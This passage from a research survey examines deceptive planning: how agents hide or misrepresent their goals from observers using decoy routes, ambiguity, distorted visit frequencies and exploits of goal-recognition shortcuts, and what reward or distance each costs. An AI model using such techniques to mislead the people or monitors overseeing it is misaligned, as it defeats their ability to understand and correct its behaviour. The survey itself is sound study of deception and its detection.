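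The radius of maximum probability has a related problem. Its formula uses the cost of getting from one goal to another, which is infinite if achieving one goal rules out the other. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, approximate the cost in such cases and use the radius in several kinds of task. Their deceptive agent repeatedly goes halfway to its real goal and then makes a detour to a random state. As written, the algorithm stops only when a random state is within the radius. If one state in 20 is, the agent needs 20 detours on average, so its plan would be very long. Thirty people who watched videos of such agents and others found the deceptive plans more suspicious than ordinary efficient ones, though the deception often delayed their suspicion.

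### Nine domains, in reverse

In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) measured the cost of the opposite aim, making a goal as easy to recognise as possible. The comparison is useful because an agent that wants to reveal its goal may also have to forgo the lowest-cost plans. For each of ten problems in nine domains, they generated up to 200 plans and picked the one with the highest average legibility across its steps. Legibility measures how clearly the plan's actions point to the real goal.

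When the observer saw every action, the chosen plans in seven of the nine domains were at most 35% longer than optimal. In one of those seven, a network-intrusion domain, they were the same length as optimal plans and no more legible. The logistics plans were 3.2 times as long as optimal ones, and the blocks-world plans 6.2 times as long. Persiani and Hellström attribute these longer plans to loops of actions that keep increasing legibility, much as laps around the museum keep adding deceptive steps.

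In logistics, a small penalty on plan length removed most of the excess, leaving plans 17% longer than optimal and still 43% more legible. In blocks world, plans remained 154% longer than optimal and were only 24% more legible. Visiting a decoy also cost the most in blocks world, so communicating through actions seems to be costly there whether the message is true or false.

### When the observer sees only part of the plan

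The observers discussed so far see every action. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) suggests that deception may be hard in this case, since the agent still has to achieve its real goal while being watched. If the observer sees less, the agent may be able to hide its goal even after achieving it.

*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) gives the example of a port where an informant knows the original stock and can tell that a crate has gone onto a ship, but not which crate. If the port loads a sensitive crate and then takes in new cargo, the informant can work out from the remaining stock which crate has left. Taking in the new cargo before loading the crate prevents this, and the plan has the same cost.

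The planner looks for a plan whose visible traces fit at least k possible goals. The tests used five possible goals and set k to 3, and the observer saw only the type of each action, such as "stack" or "load truck".

| Domain | Optimal plan | Plan that hides the goal | Extra cost | Plan that narrows the goals down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 9.6 | 12.33 | 28% | 12.4 |
| Logistics | 23.74 | 28.63 | 21% | 27.25 |
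| Driverlog (drivers and trucks) | 11.16 | 14.33 | 28% | 13.5 |

Hiding the goal this way lengthens a plan much less than visiting a decoy does, though the agent only has to create ambiguity and the observer has a poor view. The measured increase may be too high, because the planner searches using rules of thumb and may have missed shorter plans, and because plans meant to narrow the goals down were nearly as long as plans meant to hide them. But Kulkarni and colleagues left out 25 of the 150 problems because the planner ran out of time on them, and those may have needed longer plans.

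Part of the extra cost comes from guarding against an observer who has a copy of the planner and could run it once for each possible goal to see which run matches the agent's behaviour. *Explicability?* (2018) calls a plan secure if the planner would produce the same one whichever of the k possible goals was real, and notes that Masters and Sardina's deceptive plans don't meet this condition. Kulkarni and colleagues' planner picks one of the k goals at random, plans for it, and keeps only the sequence of observations. It then finds a plan for the real goal that would produce the same sequence, so the observer's chance of identifying the real goal is at most 1/k. But since every action produces one observation, an agent with a 10-action task has to take 15 actions if the randomly chosen goal needs 15.

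Price and colleagues describe a related planner that Kulkarni, Klenk and others published in 2018 for agents with limited resources. It follows the same plan for every goal until the last possible moment, then branches off. The extra cost depends on how far the lowest-cost plans for the different goals overlap. The convoy does this at no extra cost on its 12-block route.

An agent can also take extra actions to worsen the observer's view. In the 2018 version of *A Unified Framework*, a robot cook tries to hide whether it is adding sugar or salt. It uses one action to ask the person watching to stir, then picks up an unlabelled container of sugar while the person is distracted.

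## How much reward deception gives up

Some agents have no destination, such as a program that defends a computer network or a guard who patrols every night. They earn rewards for as long as they work. Such an agent may want to hide its reward function, and doing so reduces its reward rather than lengthening its route. An observer can learn what the agent values from what it does most often, so the agent has to change how often it takes each action.

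### Counting visits

The occupancy measure x(s, a) is the number of times the agent can expect to be in state s and take action a. Savas and colleagues' linear programs for paths use the same kind of count. An agent that never stops would have infinite counts, so Kim and colleagues give later steps less weight:

x(s, a) = sum over n = 1, 2, 3, … of γ^(n − 1) × P(agent is in s and takes a at step n)

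The discount factor γ is below 1. The agent takes one action at every step, so the counts add up to 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1 − γ). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) normalises the counts by dividing each one by this total.

The expected total reward is then a simple sum:

R = sum of r(s, a) × x(s, a)

A planner can therefore choose the counts directly and work out the policy from them afterwards.

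Suppose a guard chooses every night between a main warehouse, which earns a reward of 1, and a smaller one, which earns 0.8. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the discounted visits add up to 10. A guard who isn't trying to deceive anyone makes all of them to the main warehouse and earns 10. A thief who watches for long enough will conclude that the main warehouse holds the better stock.

The thief uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from behaviour. Kim and colleagues test three versions of it. Apprenticeship learning starts with a candidate reward function, computes the best policy for it, and revises the reward function until the policy's state visits match the observed ones. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the probability of an agent following a path grows exponentially with the path's reward, and searches for the reward function that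 makes the observed paths most probable. The third version does the same but represents the reward function with a neural network. All three use how often the agent visits each state, so an agent that changes its occupancy measure changes the evidence they rely on.

### Three ways to distort the counts

Kim and colleagues call the states with the highest available reward goal states and distinguish three forms of deception. Diversionary deception leads the observer to any wrong conclusion about the goal states, while targeted deception leads the observer to a particular one. Equivocal deception makes a real set of goal states and a decoy set look equally likely.

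Each form adds a term to the reward that the planner maximises. In the formulas below, x\* is the honest occupancy measure, the one that earns the most reward, and β is a weight (not the distance β used for routes).

| Form | What the planner maximises |
|---|---|
| Diversionary | R + β × sum of (x − x\*)² |
| Targeted | R − β × sum of (x − x_target)² |
| Equivocal | R − β × (visits to real goals − visits to decoy goals)² |

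A diversionary planner moves as far as it can from honest behaviour, while a targeted planner moves towards an occupancy measure designed to suggest the wrong goal. In both of these, and in equivocal deception, the agent must still visit its real goal states a minimum number of times, so it can't abandon its task. For equivocal deception, Kim and colleagues first considered requiring exactly equal visits, but some problems have no policy that satisfies this, and it leaves no way to adjust how much the agent deceives.

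The squared terms make the three planners behave differently as β rises. If the guard has no required minimum number of visits, the diversionary planner changes nothing until β reaches 0.01, then sends the guard to the small warehouse every night, which loses 20% of the reward. It never picks a mixture, because each further visit to the small warehouse lowers the reward by the same 0.2 but adds more to the squared distance than the one before. The equivocal planner moves the guard over gradually, because the penalty shrinks more slowly as the visits become more evenly split.

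### A limit on the loss

Kim and colleagues prove a limit on the lost reward for each form. All three proofs use one argument, which works for any measure of deception. Let D(x) be the amount of deception, and suppose the planner maximises R(x) + βD(x). It could have chosen the honest policy, so the deceptive policy x_d must score at least as well:

R(x_d) + βD(x_d) ≥ R(x\*) + βD(x\*)

Rearranging gives

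R(x\*) − R(x_d) ≤ β × [D(x_d) − D(x\*)]

β is the most reward the planner will give up for a unit of deception, so the deceptive policy never loses more reward than β times the deception it gains.

The argument assumes that the planner finds the best policy, or at least one that scores no worse than the honest policy. This assumption can fail for diversionary deception, because maximising a squared distance can leave the search stuck at a policy that is better than its neighbours but not the best. A user should therefore check that the result scores at least as well as the honest policy before relying on the limit.

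For diversionary deception, D is the squared distance from the honest policy. It is zero at x\*, so the loss is at most β times the sum of (x_d − x\*)². Multiplying out the square gives x_d² + x\*² − 2x_d x\*. The last term can only lower the total, because counts are never negative, and the sum of x_d² can't exceed the square of the sum of x_d, which is 1/(1 − γ)². Dividing by the honest reward R\* gives Kim and colleagues' Theorem 1:

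share of reward lost ≤ (β / R\*) × [sum of x\*² + 1/(1 − γ)²]

For equivocal deception, D is minus the squared gap between visits to real and decoy goals. It can't rise above zero, so the most deception the agent can gain is the squared gap under the honest policy. This gives Theorem 3:

share of reward lost ≤ (β / R\*) × (honest visits to real goals − honest visits to decoy goals)²

If the honest policy already visits the real and decoy goals equally often, the right-hand side is zero and deception gives up no reward, whatever the weight. The honest policy then earns the most reward and has no penalty, so no other policy can beat it. Similarly, the convoy's 12-block route gives up no reward, since the best behaviour for the real goal fits the decoy just as well.

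By the same argument, targeted deception loses at most β times the squared distance between the honest and target occupancy measures. The bound in Kim and colleagues' Theorem 2 has a longer formula and is never tighter than this one, provided the target occupancy measure also sums to 1/(1 − γ).

These limits can be far above the actual loss. The next table shows the guard's equivocal policy at different weights.

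| β | Visits to main warehouse | Visits to small warehouse | Reward lost | Limit from Theorem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.02 | 6.25 | 3.75 | 7.5% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 9% | 50% |

The guard can lose at most 10% of the reward, which happens when it divides the nights equally, but the theorem's limit on the loss keeps rising with β. The limit assumes that the agent gives up the full β in reward for every unit of deception, when it gives up less for most units. Choosing β from the theorem guarantees a minimum reward, but it doesn't guarantee that the observer will be wrong.

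### Hiding one machine among five

Kim and colleagues tested the three forms on a simulated computer network under attack. Each machine, or agent, is in one of four states (normal, targeted, exploited or breached) and can wait, defend itself or reset. Each step earns a reward of 10. Being targeted, exploited or breached reduces that by 0.1, 3 or 4 respectively, defending reduces it by 5, and resetting reduces it by 20. Some machines do real work, and the rest are decoys. The planner has to set 12⁵, or 248,832, counts for five machines with 12 state-action pairs each.

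The observer watches 500 runs of 500 steps, infers a reward function, and attacks the machine that seems most important. The next table shows how many times in 100 trials the observer, using the neural-network method, picked a real machine. For three of the six set-ups, Kim and colleagues give the values of β at which their theorems guarantee 80% of the honest reward. The limits in the last column follow from those values, because each limit is proportional to β.

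| Form | Machines | β | Real machine picked, honest policy | Real machine picked, deceptive policy | Reward lost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversionary | 1 real, 4 decoys | 0.4 | 100 | 0 | 1.96% | – |
| Diversionary | 2 real, 3 decoys | 0.4 | 100 | 0 | 0.93% | 33% |
| Targeted | 1 real, 1 target decoy, 3 others | 0.02 | 99 | 0 | 0.05% | – |
| Targeted | 1 real, 2 target decoys, 2 others | 0.02 | 100 | 0 | 0.10% | 2.4% |
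| Equivocal | 1 real, 1 target decoy, 3 others | 50 | 99 | 36 | 0.01% | – |
| Equivocal | 1 real, 2 target decoys, 2 others | 50 | 100 | 34 | 0.02% | 4.2% |

Targeted deception worked best. At every weight from 0.02 to 0.2, the observer attacked a target decoy in all 100 trials. Equivocal deception only roughly achieved its aim. An observer who finds one real machine and one decoy equally likely should pick the real one about 50 times, but the count ranged from 19 to 58 as the weight changed. A count of 36 is still well above the 20 expected from picking one of the five machines at random.

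Diversionary deception was the least predictable. With one real machine, the observer was right every time at a β of 0.3, never at 0.4, and 42 times at 0.9. The guard's planner makes similar jumps. A higher β takes the agent further from its honest behaviour, but what it does instead can still point to the real machine.

### Why the network lost so little

The baseline of 10 per step makes these percentages look small, but the low rewards for decoys have a larger effect. Kim and colleagues set them at 1% of a real machine's because decoys contribute little to the system, so a decoy that defends itself gives up only 0.05, compared with 5 for a real machine.

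If the system's reward is the sum of its machines' rewards, four honest decoys together earn 4% of what the real machine earns, or 3.8% of the total. The planner could let all four decoys earn nothing and still keep 96% of the honest reward. With two real machines and three decoys, the decoys' share is 1.5%. Every loss in the table is smaller than the decoys' share, so the real machines may hardly have changed their behaviour.

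The percentage would be much higher if the decoys had useful work to do. Suppose the whole 1.96% loss in the first row of the table came from the decoys. If their rewards were half of a real machine's rather than a hundredth, the same behaviour would lose 34% of the total. A planner with the same weight might well choose to deceive less if deception lost that much reward.

Using a worthless decoy gives up little reward here only because the decoys are separate machines, so the real machine can keep working while they mislead the observer. The guard has to be at one warehouse or the other, so each night spent at a worthless one loses that night's reward. If the small warehouse earned 0.01 rather than 0.8, dividing the nights equally would lose almost half of the reward.

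The experiment is good evidence that a system with spare machines can hide which one matters without disturbing its work much. It doesn't show that a single agent can hide what it values by giving up 2% of its reward. The rewards also leave out the price of the four extra machines, which is probably the largest cost of this kind of deception in practice.

### When the observer's belief changes the reward

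Kim and colleagues count lost reward as if the agent would have earned the full amount by being honest. But an honest agent may lose far more than a deceptive one gives up if the observer acts on what it learns. Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Deception in Optimal Control*, account for this with a belief-induced reward, which depends on the observer's current belief as well as the agent's state and action. If each new belief depends only on the previous belief and the agent's latest move, the planner can treat state and belief together as one larger state and find the best policy with ordinary methods. Cao and colleagues still start from this kind of reward in their 2026 work on observers that learn.

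In Ornik and Topcu's main example, robbers move around a grid with three banks and want to stay at one of them. Each step there earns them 10 if the police suspect a different bank and −10 if the police suspect the right one. At each step, the police keep suspecting the same bank with probability 0.9. Otherwise, they switch to a bank the robbers just moved closer to, or to the one the robbers are at.

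Honest robbers go straight to their bank and stay there. The police eventually identify their target, and the average reward tends towards −10 per step. Robbers who follow the best deceptive policy stay at their bank until the police identify it, walk towards another bank until the police believe that one is the target, and then come back. They average about 3.9 per step, compared with 10 if there were no police.

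So deception lowers the reward by 61% or raises it by 13.9 per step, depending on the comparison. The 61% loss is really due to being watched, since the robbers can't choose to be unobserved.

The police take about ten steps on average to catch on, so a typical stay at the bank earns the robbers ten rewards of 10 and one of −10, or 90 in total. Their average reward of 3.9 per step then implies a cycle of roughly 23 steps, with 12 of them away from the bank, so the robbers spend about half their time misleading the police.

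Restrictions on the agent can increase the reward it gives up by deceiving. When Ornik and Topcu barred the robbers from entering one of the decoy banks, the average reward hardly changed, because the robbers used the other decoy. Barring them from both reduced it considerably. Imperfect knowledge of the police matters less, at least in this example. Robbers who knew only that the police's chance of updating their belief was between 0.05 and 0.2, and planned for the worst case, still averaged around 3.5. Robbers who couldn't observe the police's beliefs earned less, but still far more than honest robbers.

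Ornik and Topcu point out that these police are very easy to fool. The police don't remember earlier visits, so the same trick keeps working.

Ornik and Topcu also give an example where deception directly reduces the agent's reward. The observer knows the agent's goal but not always its position, and it can cancel the agent's reward whenever its estimate of that position is within one unit of the true one. Camouflage reduces the reward by 5 per step and fails with a probability of 0.1. At its goal, an unwatched agent earns 10 per step. A camouflaged agent earns 5 until the observer spots it, while an honest one earns nothing, so camouflage is worthwhile even though it halves the reward. Once spotted, the agent walks away in plain view so that the observer follows, then returns under camouflage.

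### Dividing a team among several goals

A large team may also want to hide how many of its members will end up at each of several sites, rather than a single destination. In *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation*, Chen, Savas and colleagues (2022) treat this final allocation as fixed, so the team may move as deceptively as it likes on the way, provided the right share of its members reaches each site.

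To exaggerate towards a decoy allocation, their planner gives every action a virtual reward:

log( probability of the action under the decoy allocation / probability under the real one )

The probabilities come from the observer's model of an almost efficient team. The planner uses a linear program to maximise the sum of the rewards, weighted by the occupancy measure. To create ambiguity, it instead keeps the team's behaviour as close as possible to what the observer expects under every allocation.

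The length of the deceptive phase, T, is the only control over how much reward the team gives up. After T steps, the team takes the shortest way to its sites. Chen and colleagues suggest setting T to a whole multiple of the shortest possible travel time, which allows a lot of deception. On a grid where the team can undo every move, a wrong step adds at most two moves, so even setting T equal to the shortest travel time could make the trip three times as long. In their test on a 10-by-10 grid, they set T to 5, which could add up to 10 moves, but they don't report how many it added.

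Chen and colleagues recruited 320 people to watch the simulated teams and guess where the members would end up. Exaggeration and ambiguity both made the guesses worse, especially before step 16, and exaggeration worked better. Telling people about the deception made no consistent difference. People also tended to expect goals near the starting point, even when the team was behaving honestly, and this bias remained when the researchers flipped the map. A team whose real sites are far from the starting point may therefore get some concealment without giving up reward.

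In Chen and colleagues' model, the team deceives for T steps whether or not this helps. In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games*, by Pan, Guan and colleagues (2026), a defender deceives only when this improves its own result. The defender divides resources between a real asset and several decoys, and an attacker updates its beliefs and chooses its actions in response. A single linear program finds the equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.

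### Planners that learn from experience

Planning with a belief-induced reward requires a model of the observer and a weight that balances the observer's beliefs against ordinary reward. Liu and colleagues' 2021 ambiguity model does not need this weight. For each possible reward function, it uses a Q-function, which gives the total future reward expected after taking an action in a state. Among the actions that make progress towards the real goal, the agent picks the one that leaves the observer most uncertain. The researchers' irrationality model, which mixes irrational moves with sensible ones, does use a weight.

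The ambiguity model produced shorter paths than the irrationality model but deceived less. Liu and colleagues averaged Masters and Sardina's measure of simulation over each path, and the honest agent scored −0.24, the ambiguity model −0.16, and the most irrational agent −0.009. Adding decoys lengthened the ambiguity model's paths slightly, because each one led the agent off the direct route. The extra distance didn't always help. In a test with 69 people who knew that the agent might deceive them, those who had seen 75% of the path identified the ambiguous agent's goal slightly more often than the honest agent's when there were three possible goals. Liu and colleagues concluded that an honest agent may be better when deception matters only a little.

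Earlier path-planning tests of the ambiguity model used Q-functions calculated from a complete model of the map. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, Lewis and Miller (2023) found that the ambiguity model did badly when it had to learn its Q-functions by trial and error. It trained a separate honest learner for each goal, and these learners explored the direct routes. The deceptive agent then travelled between those routes, through places that none of the learners had explored much. Its path cost was 1.6 times the optimum. Lewis and Miller's own planner, DEAM, behaves deceptively during training, so it explores the places it will later pass through. Its path cost was 1.1 times the optimum, with no significant difference in how well the two agents hid their goals.

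Poor learning, rather than deception, therefore accounted for most of the 60%. The 10% is close to the 15% that Masters and Sardina's pruned paths added on game maps, although the two planners have different aims.

Because of discounting, this extra distance reduces the agent's reward. With Lewis and Miller's discount factor of 0.99, and ignoring the cost of each move, an agent that takes 55 steps instead of 50 loses 5% of the value of arriving. If it takes 80 steps, it loses 26%.

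Lewis and Miller also let the observer act, as a pirate who guesses the agent's goal, heads there, and tries to capture the agent. On the grid maps, the pirate caught the honest agent in 64.5% of trials and DEAM in 54.0%. It caught the badly trained ambiguity model, which deceived inefficiently, in 79.5%, so that model did worse than the honest agent.

DEAM's advantage was smaller than Lewis and Miller expected, and they found two reasons. Some detours made the pirate less sure of the real goal without changing its best guess, so it kept going the same way. Others led the pirate to believe a decoy was the real goal, but the decoy lay on the pirate's way to the real goal. In both cases, DEAM travelled further without diverting the pirate, and in some trials the pirate caught DEAM but not the honest agent. DEAM doesn't take the pirate's position into account, so it can't tell these detours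 from useful ones.

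## How the observer's expectations change the cost

The main objection to the results showing that deception costs little is that the observer is easy to fool. Masters and Sardina's pruned paths were only 15% longer than the shortest ones on the game maps, but the observer was a formula that assumes a fairly efficient agent and doesn't account for why the agent might take a detour. Other observers may expect more wandering, grow suspicious of detours, or remember earlier trips. Some of these differences raise the cost of deception and others lower it.

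### How much wandering the observer expects

Under the cost-difference formula, the observer's odds depend on the gap between two goals' cost differences, divided by alpha. If there are only two goals and they start out equally likely, the decoy reaches a probability of q when its cost difference is lower than the real goal's by

α × ln( q / (1 − q) )

Opening a gap of this size adds at least that much distance to the agent's route. Doubling alpha doubles this minimum. The next table shows the probability that the convoy's observer assigns to the museum at three points on the road north, and the extra distance the convoy needs to reach the embassy afterwards.

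| Alpha | 7 blocks north (2 extra blocks) | 8 blocks north (4 extra) | At the museum (8 extra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 98% | over 99% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 4 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 8 | 56% | 62% | 73% |
| 20 | 52% | 55% | 60% |

To make the observer 88% sure of the museum, the convoy has to add 2 blocks if alpha is 1, 4 if it is 2, and 8 if it is 4. If alpha is 8, no route can make the observer that sure, because the gap at the museum is the largest on the map.

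Alpha doesn't affect ties between goals, because it doesn't change how the goals rank, so the 15% figure for pruned paths holds at any alpha. An agent that only wants to keep its goal from standing out can ignore alpha, but an agent that wants the observer to be confident about the wrong goal has to account for it.

Savas and colleagues found a similar pattern on a small grid with obstacles, where each step costs 10 and the agent exaggerates towards a single decoy. When alpha is 1 or less, the observer expects an agent bound for the real goal to visit only cells on the shortest paths there. The agent can mislead this observer by avoiding those cells, without going near the decoy. As alpha rises, such a small deviation stops looking odd to the observer, and the agent moves closer to the decoy. When alpha is 20 or more, the agent takes a shortest path and doesn't try to deceive.

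The agent gives up on misleading an observer who expects random movement, because that observer finds the two goals equally likely wherever the agent is. Every step then costs about 1, so the lowest-cost plan is the one with the fewest steps. The agent loses little by giving up, since such an observer can't learn much from an honest path either.

A tolerant observer can even reduce the cost of concealment. Suppose the assassin sets out once the embassy's probability reaches 90%. On the 12-block route, this happens two blocks after the convoy turns east if alpha is 1, and three blocks after if alpha is 2. If alpha is 8, the probability is only 82% even when the convoy reaches the embassy.

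Values of alpha don't carry over from one model to another. An alpha of 20 with steps that cost 10 gives the same ratio as the convoy's alpha of 2 with blocks that cost 1, yet the convoy's observer is easy to mislead. The difference comes from the smoothed cost that Savas and colleagues use, which has a threshold for alpha that the simple formula lacks. Their observer expects the agent to value unpredictability, by as much as α × ln 4 per step when there are four directions to choose from. If alpha is 20, that is 27.7 per step, far more than the step costs, so the observer expects the agent to prefer wandering to reaching its goal.

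Savas and colleagues also assume that the agent knows alpha. They suggest learning it from demonstrations if the observer cooperates, but an assassin won't cooperate. If the convoy plans for an alpha of 1 and the true value is 4, it drives 2 extra blocks and the observer becomes 62% sure of the museum instead of the planned 88%. If it plans for 4 and the true value is 1, it drives 8 extra blocks when 2 would have been enough.

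Human observers may not use the same alpha for every agent. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger propose in *Beyond rationality* that people expect each agent to be efficient relative to that agent's own baseline. If so, a driver known for wandering would need a larger feint to mislead an observer than a driver known for taking the quickest road.

### When the detour gives the agent away

A detour adds distance, and it can also make the observer suspicious. Detours are hard for the observer to recognize because every trip looks wasteful for most goals. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, give the example of a cook who may be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes wastes effort for two of these dishes but is normal for the third, whereas heating the oven is strange because none of the three needs it.

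They therefore measure rationality using the goal for which the agent's behaviour is closest to optimal. For each goal, they divide the optimal cost from the start by the cost of the lowest-cost plan that includes everything the agent has done so far, then take the highest ratio. This ratio is 1 as long as the agent is on an optimal route to some goal, and it falls when the agent's actions are wasteful for every goal. Their formula multiplies the cost differences by this ratio raised to a power. In effect, alpha rises automatically as the agent wastes more effort, and the power determines how fast.

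In one of Masters and Sardina's examples, an agent heads efficiently for one of three goals, and their formula gives that goal a probability of 98%. The agent then walks in a loop back to the same cell. The probability drops to 58% after one loop, 43% after two, and close to a third after many, which is no better than a guess. Under Ramírez and Geffner's formula, with a setting that makes it cautious at first, the probability instead rises from 42% on the first visit to 48% after many loops. Masters and Sardina prove that Ramírez and Geffner's formula always raises the probability of the goal it first ranked highest when the waste is the same for every goal.

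The new formula never changes the ranking of the goals, so every deceptive step is still deceptive and the pruned paths still cost 15% extra. But the same extra distance now creates a weaker false impression. Masters and Sardina suggest treating very low confidence as a sign of possible deception, or as a reason to have a person watch the agent next time.

A deceptive path that costs only slightly more than the optimal one gives the observer little warning. Suppose its extra cost is a fraction x of the optimal cost. From any point along it, the agent can reach the real goal for a total cost no greater than that of the full path, so the ratio for the real goal is at least 1 / (1 + x), and the rationality measure can't be lower than that. The measure never falls below 0.87 on a path that is 15% too long, but it may fall to 0.57 on one that is 74% too long, like the average trip through the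 decoy.

The warning also comes late. The measure stays at 1 while the convoy drives north, because that is fully consistent with a trip to the museum. It starts to fall only when the convoy turns away from the museum or drives past it.

Even then, the formula's estimate changes far less than a person's would. A person would rule out the museum as soon as the convoy drove past it. When the convoy is one block past the museum, scaling its usual cost differences by the square of the rationality measure lowers the museum's probability only from 95% to 89%, because the formula counts driving past as a waste of just two blocks, one out and one back.

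The 20-block route is therefore the worst of the three for misleading a human observer. It reveals that the embassy is the goal when the convoy is still ten blocks away, while the 12-block route hides the goal until the convoy is six blocks away and adds no distance. A feint meant for people should stop short of the decoy, unless the agent might still be heading for another decoy.

People who try to deceive sometimes take long detours. In *Recognizing Deception in Trajectories*, Jian, Matsuka and Nickerson asked people to draw paths that would mislead an imaginary observer, and found that the drawings revealed the intention to deceive. According to Masters and Sardina, the participants typically chose very wasteful paths, such as spirals and zigzags. In *Towards deceptive intention* (2006), a companion study with 33 participants, Jian, Matsuka and colleagues found that most thought it more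 important to avoid looking suspicious than to be deceitful. Someone with that priority would do better with an efficient path that is consistent with several goals.

A detour can also look less suspicious to an observer who knows that people make mistakes. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models an observer that allows for planning errors, in a maze where the agent needs keys to reach coloured gems. The model's guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with those of eight people on ten paths, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. The correlation was 0.80 for a comparison model that kept favouring the first gem after the agent had turned back. Eight people is a very small sample, but the results suggest that people notice when an agent turns back and change their guess. A feint would then stop working at the turn, well before the agent reaches the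 radius.

Efficient motion may not be the easiest for people to interpret. *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* cites experiments in which people often recognised the goal quickly from motion that was far from optimal, and more slowly from optimal motion. An agent that lengthens its path to mislead an observer could therefore reveal its goal sooner.

### Observers who stick to their first impression

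Some observers are easier to fool than one that follows the usual formula, which starts from the original probabilities at every step. Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021), in *Extended Goal Recognition*, model an observer that starts from its latest belief instead. At each step it multiplies that belief by the evidence from the whole route so far, so it counts the early moves repeatedly. Masters and colleagues accept that this may be a mistake, but think people make it. They cite an earlier experiment in which people committed to a goal too soon and held on to it for too long.

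How long a feint works depends heavily on the kind of observer. The next table shows, for three observers, how far the convoy still has to drive at its last deceptive point. The first observer considers only the convoy's latest move, the second uses the cost-difference formula, and the third carries its beliefs forward with a fixed alpha.

| Route | Extra blocks | Latest move only | Cost-difference formula | Beliefs carried forward |
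|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn after 6 blocks | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Turn after 8 blocks | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Museum first | 8 | 10 | 6 | 1 |

Against the first observer, a longer feint makes things worse because the convoy is further from the embassy when it turns. Against the third, the longest feint hides the embassy until the convoy is one block away. The observer has become so confident that the convoy is going to the museum that nine moves away from the museum and towards the embassy haven't overturned that belief. The radius of maximum probability doesn't limit this observer.

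Masters and colleagues also let the observer's confidence rise when the agent does what the observer expected. In their three-goal example, an agent zigzags before reaching one of the goals. The standard formula gives that goal a probability of 49%, more than either of the others, but the biased observer is still 96% sure of a different goal, the one it first thought likely.

The model by Masters and colleagues also includes lapses of attention and memory. When two things happen at once, the observer remembers only one, usually the one that is more striking or fits better with what it has already seen. An agent can make an event twice as striking by doubling its normal cost, so it could use a distraction instead of a detour. An observer who has forgotten where the trip began may also calculate cost differences from the wrong place. Masters and colleagues present these as worked examples of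 how people might be fooled, and didn't test them on people.

Shortcuts in software can have a similar effect. Masters and Sardina describe a recogniser by Vered and Kaminka that saves time by permanently ruling out any goal the agent turns away from. The convoy could exploit this by driving one block too far north. That would add two blocks to the trip, and the recogniser would rule out the embassy for the rest of it.

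### What people guessed

Savas and colleagues ran two online studies to find out whether their planner deceives people. In the first, 320 people saw part of a path on a 9-by-9 grid with obstacles and two possible goals. They guessed where the agent was going and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. There were four kinds of path:

- a shortest path to the real goal
- a path from Savas and colleagues' linear program, which exaggerates towards the decoy
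- a path that visits the decoy first
- a path from an older method for robots by Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, which starts with the shortest path and adjusts it little by little to suggest the decoy

Each person saw only the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of one path, and 20 people saw each of the 16 combinations of path and percentage. The linear program's paths produced ten times as many wrong guesses as the shortest path and twice as many as the older method's. Both the linear program's paths and the visit to the decoy misled people up to the halfway point. With the older method, people confidently picked the real goal after the first quarter.

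The gradual adjustments failed here because of the obstacles. A path that goes round the other side of an obstacle may be much more deceptive, but small changes to the shortest path won't produce it.

The second study compared the last three methods, using 240 people and four possible goals. It had the same four-stage design, again with 20 people for each combination, but this time people also named the goal they thought second most likely. The linear program misled people significantly more than visiting a decoy did. It was no better than the older method when only first guesses counted, but it was clearly better when second guesses counted too, because people who saw the other two kinds of path often named the real goal second.

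Savas and colleagues don't report the path lengths, so the studies show how well each method deceives but not what it costs. The cost is harder to see because the stages are percentages of each path's own length. Halfway along the 12-block route, the convoy is six blocks from the embassy. Halfway along the 20-block route, it is at the museum, ten blocks from the embassy. If people are wrong at the halfway point of both routes, the agent on the longer one has achieved less for the extra distance, because it is still further from its goal.

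In the second study, the nearest decoy lay on the way to the real goal, so an agent could visit it first and still take the shortest path. That path deceived people less than the linear program did. The linear program may have needed a longer path to do better, but it could also have found a different path of the same length.

The degrees of freedom printed for the first study are also odd. They fit three methods and 240 people, so Savas and colleagues may have copied them from the second study. But the tenfold difference in wrong guesses is too large to depend on the details of the test.

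### An observer that learns from earlier trips

The people in these studies each saw only one path, so they couldn't learn the agent's habits as a regular observer could. *GRAIL* (2026) tests goal-recognition programs that learn from recorded journeys and don't assume efficiency. When the recorded agents were inefficient in a consistent way, one version identified the correct goal out of four every time after seeing 30% of the journey. A program that assumes efficiency treats the same quirks as noise. If an agent makes the same detour on every trip, an observer who has learned its habits can use the detour to identify its goal.

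Suppose half of the convoy's trips go to the embassy and half to the museum, and every embassy trip uses the 16-block route. All trips then begin with eight blocks north. An observer who has learned this gives each goal 50% at that corner, instead of giving the museum 88%. The feint still adds four blocks to each embassy trip, but it only keeps the two goals equally likely to the observer for eight blocks instead of six. Because the museum trips are no longer than before, the average trip is 18% longer.

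The same reasoning limits any agent whose habits don't change. Once the observer knows those habits, the probability it gives each goal is the share of similar trips that ended there. If there are K equally common goals, the average probability it gives the real one can't fall below 1/K, because trips to the likelier goals are also more frequent. The agent can keep such an observer from learning anything about the goal, but can't mislead it on average. The 12-block route reaches this limit without adding distance, since the convoy drives the same first six blocks to either goal.

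To do better than that, the agent has to change its behavior faster than the observer learns it. Cao and colleagues tested this over 400 consecutive trips, on grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 cells with five possible goals. The observer was a neural network first trained on shortest paths. On each trip it saw between 40% and 60% of the path and gave a probability for every goal. After the trip, the observer received the full path and the real goal and updated slightly, while the agent received the observer's predictions. They repeated the whole experiment 100 times with different random seeds.

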